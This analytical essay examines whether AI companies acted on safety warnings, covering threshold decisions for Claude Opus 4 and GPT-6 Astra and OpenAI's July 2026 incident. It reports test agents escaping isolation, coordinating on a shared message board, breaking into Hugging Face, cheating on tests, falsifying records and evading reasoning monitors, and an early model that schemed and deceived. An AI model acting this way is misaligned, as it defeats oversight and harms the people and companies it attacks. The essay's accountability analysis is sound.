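The documents that could test it are also in dispute. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers are trying to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed in the California case. In October, the company went to the province's Supreme Court to challenge the privacy commissioner's order to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler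 Ridge shooting*, 2026).

The commissioner's office has also pressed OpenAI on user privacy. OIPC's *Newsroom* lists a joint investigation by Canadian regulators that led to better privacy for ChatGPT users in May 2026, three months after the shooting.

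## What AI companies did when models reached danger thresholds

The rule OpenAI applied to the Tumbler Ridge user covered individual accounts. AI companies also have safety frameworks for whole models, which set out the safeguards needed when a model's capabilities reach a given threshold. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several times that a model had reached, or might have reached, one of these thresholds. Each time, the company strengthened its safeguards and released the model.

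The companies took some action in each of these cases. But each release involved smaller choices, such as which safeguards to leave out, how long to pause and whose advice to take, and these can be classified like any other decisions.

| Release | Finding | What the rule required | Decision | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Might help novices make biological weapons | Stronger protections unless the model is clearly below the threshold | Released with the stronger protections | Anthropic could not rule out the need for them |
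| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Might help novices create a known biological threat | Tighter security and safeguards against misuse | Released as a "High" model | Precaution |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Might automate cyberattacks | The same, plus safeguards against the model itself in large-scale internal use | Released with limits on security work | Precaution; OpenAI said the extra safeguards did not apply |
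| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified "Critical" safeguards | Some work paused, then release | The safeguards reduce the risk enough |

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels. At level 2, which covered all its models until May 2025, the company trains models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protects the models from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 protections have to withstand sophisticated attackers, though not states.

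Anthropic has to move up a safety level if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Claude Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons in internal tests. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out, so it applied level 3. It kept the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at level 2, according to Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for both models.

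Anthropic could respond quickly because it had started early. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting level 3 protections in place while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them.

A rule like this makes attribution easier because doubt triggers the safeguards. At the invented company, a head of releases who thought the test network was too easy could keep the release date and say nothing. Under Anthropic's rule, that person would have to argue that the model was well below the threshold, and an inquiry could later ask to see the argument.

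In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. When a journalist asked about this in May 2025, the company replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for level 4. The policy did not contain the detailed tests meant to show when a model was getting close to those thresholds. Anthropic had also updated the policy on 14 May, about a week before the release, and critics said the update weakened the security requirements. The timing alone doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to suit the model.

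### Apollo Research's advice

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. The company said it had since dealt with a training problem behind much of the behaviour, and that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use.

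None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned deception, so the policy didn't prescribe a response. The company followed Apollo's advice in a narrow sense, since it did not release the version Apollo had tested. Whether it really heeded the warning depends on whether the fix worked. The obvious way to check was to have Apollo test the final model, and critics objected that Anthropic had not done so.

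Anthropic seems to have believed the warning about the early version, then judged that it no longer applied. That judgement may well have been right, but it relied on the company's assessment of its own fix. An inquiry should ask who decided against a second outside test, and whether the launch date left time for one.

### Two precautionary ratings at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical capability creates a new kind of risk. Harm counts as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

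According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level and described the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

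OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February 2026, describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in that field, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI withheld the full access that would let customers automate its use at scale. It also restricted more sensitive security work to vetted professionals.

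Rating a model High as a precaution makes the company less likely to ignore an ambiguous result, but it leaves unclear whether the model meets the High threshold or is only treated as if it does. If a required safeguard later turned out to be missing, the company could argue that the requirement had never applied, and the rating alone would not be enough to refute that.

### The Midas Project's complaint

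Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put its framework's misalignment safeguards in place before it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The framework calls for these safeguards, which protect against a model acting against its developers' intentions, for models rated High in cybersecurity. The group also argued that releasing the model without them broke SB 53, a California law that bars AI companies from making misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks.

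OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reported that OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

The dispute is about two neighbouring columns of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The autonomy condition appears in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that a model with both abilities could get past the company's controls and undermine its efforts to manage every other danger. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, since readers will look for requirements in the safeguards column. But OpenAI's reading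 isn't absurd, because the safeguards are meant to address the risk described in the next column.

An appendix to the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims a company could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the argument by accepting that the requirement applied and trying to meet it with tests showing that the model could not act alone. Instead, it set out its narrower reading in the safety report for the same model. Because OpenAI published that reading on the day it benefited from it, the reading is weak evidence of what the rule originally meant. Drafts from April 2025, when OpenAI adopted the wording, would be much better evidence.

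OpenAI did not overlook the requirement, since it had published an interpretation of it before the complaint. It may have always read the framework this way and so seen nothing to respond to. Or it may have adopted this reading because the safeguards weren't ready, which would be deliberate inaction. The public evidence doesn't show which is true. Doubts about the safeguards came up again in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put them in place before its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

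### GPT-6 Astra and the order to halt

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

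On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. Earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks. On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back.

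On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its posts don't name who approved the release, but the 2025 framework gives such decisions to the chief executive or someone they designate.

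It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development. The company stopped some development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Continuing that work would break the rule if Astra counted as Critical from 6 August, but at that point OpenAI had only failed to rule out that it was Critical. The required halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" Critical safeguards, which could mean writing them down before anyone has built or tested them.

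*Path to Astra* sets goals for the safeguards, such as preventing attackers from using the model and quickly containing unauthorised actions, but no pass mark. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the paper doesn't state what refusal rate would have delayed the release.

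#### A risk OpenAI accepted openly

One of Astra's safeguards is monitors that read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that the evasion occurred largely when testers had asked for it and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. It also cited simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable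 in other settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company takes the trend in monitoring seriously. OpenAI therefore understood and believed a warning about one of its own safeguards, and deliberately accepted the remaining risk rather than wait. It did add other protections, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. It also argued that defenders should be able to use such models to find flaws before attackers do. Outsiders can dispute these reasons because OpenAI disclosed the finding.

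### What the UK institute found in December

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and again gave it a Critical rating. About a week before that launch, AISI had tested a pre-release version on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three models:

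| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Earlier AISI networks contained a weak point for the models to find, but AISI did not plant one in the Zero Energy network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for a lot longer. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

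The test was still easier than a real attack would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off its cyber safeguards. The rating concerns what the model itself can do, so these points don't count against it.

AISI's work helps attribute responsibility mainly because OpenAI can hardly claim later that it doubted Astra's abilities. However, the institute published its findings on 1 December, three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they confirmed that decision but could not have informed it. An inquiry into the November release would need to establish when OpenAI received the results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

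### How vague thresholds hide the reason for inaction

OpenAI's High threshold includes automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, while its Critical threshold refers to "hardened" ones. Zero Energy follows many best practices in cyber defence, so people could honestly disagree about which description fits it. The choice matters because a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one requires a halt to development.

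Suppose OpenAI had looked at the same evidence and rated Astra High instead of Critical. Its leaders might have sincerely thought that the test systems were only reasonably hardened. They might not have believed the danger was real, and attributed Astra's successful attacks to luck. Or they might have accepted that the model was Critical and chosen the lower rating to avoid the halt. In all three cases, OpenAI would have published the same rating and could have given the same explanation of what "hardened" means.

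A numerical threshold would make the last possibility easier to detect, but a company that applied it mechanically could rely on a score it had reason to distrust. Astra scored 100% on a public test called ExploitBench, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. To check, it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws.

OpenAI tries to combine the two approaches in its framework. It sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance, then has an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, make a judgement from all the evidence. This is reasonable if the committee writes down why it departed from the indicative result, and OpenAI promises in the framework to document its decisions and reasoning. An investigator with those documents could tell fairly well whether the company disbelieved a warning or believed it and refused to act, but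 the public usually sees only the conclusion.

The framework's standard for safeguards has the same weakness. *Path to Astra* concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as the framework requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework doesn't say how much assurance the safeguards must provide and so isn't much of a commitment. The critique also credits OpenAI for prominently including the risk from misaligned models inside the company. The Midas Project's later complaint was about that provision, partly because its conditions were unclear.

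### Written permission not to respond

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

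If OpenAI ever used this clause, its announcement would amount to an admission that it knew what its normal rule required and had decided not to do it. No one would need internal emails to establish whether OpenAI had missed the danger. People could still dispute whether the clause's conditions were met, particularly the one about overall risk.

That condition still lets small increases in risk add up across companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a severe attack to 10%. OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and adds one percentage point, which it does not consider meaningful. Four more companies each add another point, comparing the risk with the level the previous company left, and the chance reaches 15%. Requiring each company to be safer than its rival doesn't prevent this, because the comparison is with the least careful developer.

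In its August and September posts about Astra, OpenAI argues that the safeguards were sufficient instead of invoking the clause. That is a stronger claim, and critics can test it.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a broader change, dropping its unconditional promise to pause if it could not provide the safeguards that a model required. The revised policy also separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Kaplan argued that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. One objection is that competition is strongest when models are most capable, so a company that drops its promise because of competition will do so when people most need the promise kept.

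After a revision like this, a company can continue without adequate safeguards and still comply with its own rules. The revision then matters more than whether the company follows the rules, much as the wording of OpenAI's police rule mattered more than its application in June 2025. Investigators would at least know whom to ask about the revision, because Anthropic's policy in 2025 had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approve them, in consultation with an outside trust.

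Other clauses allow inaction without any announcement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the company's leaders can reject them or decide without the group. The board can reverse the leaders' decision. If the group recommended a delay and the leaders refused, the internal record would be close to proof of deliberate inaction, but OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to publish the disagreement.

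### Cases that never become public

Most of what outsiders know about threshold decisions is what companies choose to disclose. Companies have good reason to publicise the safeguards they added, but much less reason to announce that they did nothing about a worrying result. Suppose companies obtain 20 worrying results, add safeguards after eight of them and announce all eight. They do nothing about the other 12, and leaks reveal two of those. The public record would then show companies responding in eight cases out of ten, when they actually responded in eight out of 20.

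The reporting rules make this bias worse. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, and to describe its safeguards if a model is beyond the High threshold. The public therefore gets less information about a model that OpenAI rates just below High, although investigators might most want to examine that rating.

Published test results can also be incomplete. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which examined company reports in early 2025, distinguishes tests of a model's raw abilities from tests with safeguards switched on. OpenAI had published results from both kinds of test for its model o1. For Gemini 1.5, Google had published only results with safeguards on, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

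The same work shows why it is necessary to test both a model's abilities and its safeguards. In a small trial on questions about chemical weapons, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests, so they looked about equally safe. But o1 answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for Gemini. If someone had found a way around the safeguards, o1 would have been the more dangerous model. A company that publishes only its refusal rates can withhold a warning about what its model is able to do.

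OpenAI's framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, unless the material is too sensitive. Employees may therefore know of cases in which the group asked for more safeguards and the leaders refused, but the public would learn of them only through a leak, a lawsuit or an inquiry with the power to demand documents.

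## The warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep each in an isolated environment without internet access. Some got onto the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and took private data and code. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this; they were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

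Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had been leaving notes for one another on a server OpenAI provided for installing software. OpenAI calls these notes a "message board". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack.

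People at OpenAI first noticed the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| 2026 | What came to light | Who knew | What they understood | What they could have done | Recorded reason for not doing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An unnamed internal team | What the agents had done; how serious they thought it was is unknown | Stop the training run or alert security leaders | None |
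| 27 June | Agents were scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call responders | Agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board and a way into the network | Stop the test | None; they advised that stopping was not required |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the server | Responders and their leaders | The server needed repairs; the leaders did not grasp the message board | Keep hacking tests switched off | None; OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July |
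| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Anyone who read the announcement | OpenAI's own data might be affected | Search OpenAI's records for contact with Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | Someone was using the server's credentials in unusual ways | Responders | Agents in the hacking test were responsible | Stop the tests | They began stopping them that day |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Responders, then Hugging Face | The two companies were probably investigating the same attack | Tell Hugging Face and contain the agents | They did both |

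### OpenAI's account of itself

Almost everything in the table comes from OpenAI, which also decided what the report would cover. The company writes that it concentrated on technical lessons and was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. The report therefore gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute, but it names no employees, quotes no messages between staff and gives hardly any reasons for their decisions. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The METR and Redwood Research inquiry did not cover the company's response. California's suit over the attack may eventually make staff messages public.

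The report ends with a chronology of dozens of events. It includes the alerts of 5 and 19 July but omits the May discovery and the 27 June alert, which appear only in the main text. OpenAI's companion post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions the May discovery but not the June alert. Someone who read only the post would think that OpenAI's security staff first noticed a problem in July.

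The two documents also differ in one important word. In the report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which means only that one was possible. In the post, it writes that they "should have", which comes close to admitting fault. OpenAI does not identify the signals in either document. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", but an investigator needs to separate missing a sign from noticing it and failing to act.

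OpenAI's statement that its staff received warnings in May and June is credible because the warnings embarrass the company. OpenAI has not said why staff did so little about them, and that silence is much harder to interpret.

### The discovery in May

In May, a team noticed one agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI mentions this in only one sentence of the report and doesn't identify the team or say whether anyone stopped the training run, reported the discovery or found it strange.

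According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the break-in on 5 July did not know what the agents had been doing on the board. If so, they missed the May warning, probably because nobody told them about it.

The team had seen the behaviour, so it is more likely to have disbelieved the warning, meaning that it did not expect the behaviour to cause harm. OpenAI's staff were used to models that cheat. The company describes cheating as a common problem in training, and most of it consists of finding answers on public websites. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Engineers had similarly become used to O-ring damage before the Challenger launch.

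The team may also not have known whom to tell. OpenAI acknowledges that behaviour like this doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. After the attack, it promised clearer rules on what staff must report, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. If those rules were unclear in May, the failure to report was probably inadvertent.

It is also possible that the team reported its discovery and a manager decided to do nothing. If the manager believed the warning, that inaction would be deliberate. OpenAI's account does not mention such a manager. Employees later told The New York Times that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and that the company had ignored them or acted too slowly. A dated message from the team would show whether the May discovery was one of those concerns.

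### The alert on 27 June

On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find ones it can use. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. The July attack also came from this test. The responders found that the agents were using a server to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

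The responders had received this warning and understood at least part of it, but they probably thought it was not serious. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a scan could easily look like an agent trying too hard at its task.

The on-call staff also seem to have missed the most alarming fact, that agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before and created accounts for themselves. When responders examined the server on 5 July, they found an unauthorised account and other signs of the takeover. OpenAI writes that they found this evidence "this time", which implies that nobody had found it on 27 June. Two days after the on-call staff gave their advice, agents ran their own commands on the server for the first time.

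Invented figures can illustrate how likely the responders needed to think a break-in was before pausing the test made sense. Suppose a one-day pause would cost $100,000, and a break-in at another company would cost $50 million, half of which the pause would prevent. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.4% ($100,000 divided by $25 million). The threshold was 8% in the earlier example of delaying a model's release. Pausing an internal test usually costs much less than delaying a product, so weaker evidence can justify it.

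It seems more likely that the on-call staff didn't believe the agents were dangerous than that they knew and let the test continue to avoid delaying the results. Executives had reportedly told other employees that tests needed to move quickly, but nothing in the report links that pressure to the on-call staff. They had little to gain from finishing the test on time and would probably have taken some of the blame for a break-in.

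This conclusion depends partly on whether the responders used the term "message board" or OpenAI introduced it in its report, which it wrote after weeks of studying the agents' messages. If the June records mention only unexpected files on a server, the responders missed that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI also doesn't say who received the responders' advice. Somebody else may have had the authority to stop the test and relied on them to judge the danger.

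Stopping this test alone would not have prevented the attack, which came from tests that OpenAI started after the repairs in July. But a thorough investigation could have uncovered the takeover eight days sooner, and the leaders would probably have learned about the message board before they had to decide on the restart.

### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it went offline. While restoring it the next day, responders discovered the takeover and opened a security incident. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. A rebuilt server was running within five and a half hours.

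OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were back on the internet by a different route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained to Altman that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after both the June and July alerts. The complaint is accurate for June but a little unfair for July, when the company repaired the server before restarting the hacking tests.

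#### What the leaders knew

OpenAI states in the report that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This could mean that nobody told the leaders about the board, or that they had a description of it and did not see why it mattered. They missed the warning in either case, but the two failures need different remedies. On-call staff had found the board eight days earlier, so an investigator should first check whether the leaders had the June records.

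OpenAI's statement is weak evidence because it is self-serving, and the repairs are better evidence of whether its leaders understood the message board. OpenAI removed a shared credential, blocked vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could send to it. It describes none of these measures as an attempt to stop agents communicating, and the rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect. Leaders who understood the board would probably have tried to stop the agents from creating another one.

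The message board made a restart more dangerous because one agent's discovery could help all the others. Wijk and colleagues report that the new tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 20,000 agents and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new way onto the internet. On average two would succeed, and the chance that at least one would is about 86%. Without the board, OpenAI would have had to deal with about two escaped agents, but a single successful agent that posted instructions there could let out every agent that read them.

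Rebuilding the server also could not undo what the research model had learned. It was partly trained while agents could use the board and reach the internet. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. If leaders had known this, they would have had good reason to doubt that new restrictions on the server were enough.

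#### Why ignorance is only a partial excuse

Even without knowing about the board, the leaders knew that agents in a test had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers. They also knew that the agents had used a previously unknown flaw, because OpenAI reported it to the server's manufacturer on 6 July. A model that finds one such flaw may well find another. The leaders could have waited, restarted with a few agents or removed the server from the tests, as OpenAI did after 20 July.

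The test results also contained a warning that nobody seems to have recognised. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. After the attack, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these 198. It could have used the results it already had to identify the tasks where agents were likely to get stuck and look for another way to pass.

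The leaders therefore seem to have missed the warning about communication between agents. They believed the warning about the takeover and made repairs in response, but probably underestimated the remaining danger. That misjudgement is closer to disbelief than to deliberate inaction.

Deliberate inaction is easier to imagine here than in June, because someone approved a new round of hacking tests two days after OpenAI learned that agents had hacked the company. A tight schedule would explain the hurry. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart, and the only reason it gives is the repairs. If a message from 6 or 7 July showed that this person accepted that another escape was likely, it would be strong evidence of deliberate inaction.

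### Hugging Face's announcement and the alert on 19 July

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

By then OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, scan a network and take over a server. No single person is known to have had all this information, and OpenAI does not report that anyone connected it with the announcement. The company most likely missed this warning because nobody realized it might concern OpenAI's own agents.

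Someone may have suspected the agents and stayed silent while looking for proof. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it found the credentials, and publicly disclosed its role a day later, which counts slightly against this. But its role would have been hard to hide by then, because Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

An earlier connection could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which was over by 13 July, but it might have protected OpenAI, where agents were still trying to get deeper into the company's network.

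Responders acted slowly on the alert of 19 July. It came at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI has since started building a system for halting tests quickly, which suggests that responders lacked a good way to do so in July. They may also have doubted the alert at first, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone argued for letting the tests continue.

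### The monitors that were not running

In the companion post, OpenAI says the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The technical report is less direct, saying that monitoring had mostly covered the company's internal coding work rather than its research, and that the current system would have caught the agents if it had been running.

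The agents often described their actions openly. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this was arguably unauthorised. A fairly simple monitor could have flagged that message.

OpenAI claims that its monitors, as of August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but for its review of the attack, OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. It doesn't report how the version available in June would have performed.

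The agents also tried to falsify records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Fortune (2026) questioned how effective this type of monitoring is and reported a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, that future models may not reason in ordinary language.

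An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, responders already knew about the message board and advised against stopping the test. Monitors might have given them better evidence, such as agents' statements that they were breaking the rules, but the responders could still have reached the same decision.

#### Was this a choice not to look?

OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability, but that reason doesn't apply to monitors that only read and report. Cost may have played a part, since monitoring takes computing power and OpenAI says it is now spending significantly more on monitoring.

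The monitors did not cover these tests, so they produced no warning. Somebody had to decide what the monitors would cover, so this was probably an earlier choice not to look. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI prioritized coding work, and nothing shows that anyone left out the tests to avoid bad news. People could mistake the lack of an alert for a sign that nothing was wrong, as with the listening devices that Israel left off in 1973.

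The best alternative explanation is that nobody considered whether to monitor these tests. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked OpenAI in August about reports that it evaluates models on a separate system that is not monitored by default. If those reports are correct, the relevant decision was to leave monitoring off by default, which someone may have done long before ExploitGym existed.

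The House members also asked about a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If staff disconnected them, that would be further evidence that OpenAI chose not to look. If agents did it, the disconnections were a warning that monitoring needed protection. According to Casar, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied these cases in any document by 2 September.

### The employees' emails

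On 29 September The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard reprinted the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The Times had seen the messages, so this is stronger evidence than employees' memories alone.

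凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times article, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to security, took every concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting problems. He added that it had slowed some AI development and was improving its practices, but recognised that it needed to move faster. In these remarks, he did not dispute that the employees sent the emails or that the executives gave that answer.

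#### Did the emails concern the same tests?

The Times article does not specify which tests the employees meant. The emails were sent months before the attack, so they were very unlikely to be about the tests that OpenAI started after 7 July. The executives also mentioned a release date, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol took the same test, and one monitoring policy may have covered both models.

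| What the emails may have concerned | What the executives would have known | What this would mean for the July monitoring gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitoring policy that applied to ExploitGym | Tests like this one had too little monitoring | The executives heard a warning about the gap and left it open |
| Tests of other models, with similar gaps | OpenAI had a general weakness in monitoring | They had reason to check other tests, but may not have known about this gap |
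| Tests with separate monitoring arrangements | One group of tests had a problem | The emails show what the executives gave priority to, but little about July |

If the emails concerned the policy behind the July tests, the executives' reply would be the strongest public evidence of deliberate inaction in this case. They cited the schedule and, as far as the Times reports, did not argue that the employees were wrong. The reply would also mean that they had considered the monitoring gap and chosen not to close it, which is worse than never having thought about it.

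Even then, as with the invented head of releases, a reply about the date doesn't prove that the executives believed the warning. They may have thought the existing monitoring was good enough, so they only needed to mention the schedule. An investigator would need the full exchange, especially anything the executives wrote about the danger.

The emails most likely mean that the executives received a warning about monitoring and deliberately put speed first. It is less certain that they accepted a risk like the July attack, since the employees are not reported to have predicted that agents would escape and break into another company.

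#### How leaders treated other warnings

According to 凤凰网, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved. The article doesn't name the executives who answered the emails, and OpenAI doesn't name the leaders who handled the July break-in, so it is unclear whether the same people were involved in both.

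OpenAI's responses to two other warnings give some idea of how receptive it was. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI first questioned their methods, and Stuckey criticised them in a shared Slack channel. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September another group's report made little progress through the official channel until one of the researchers contacted friends at OpenAI and also Stuckey, who responded promptly.

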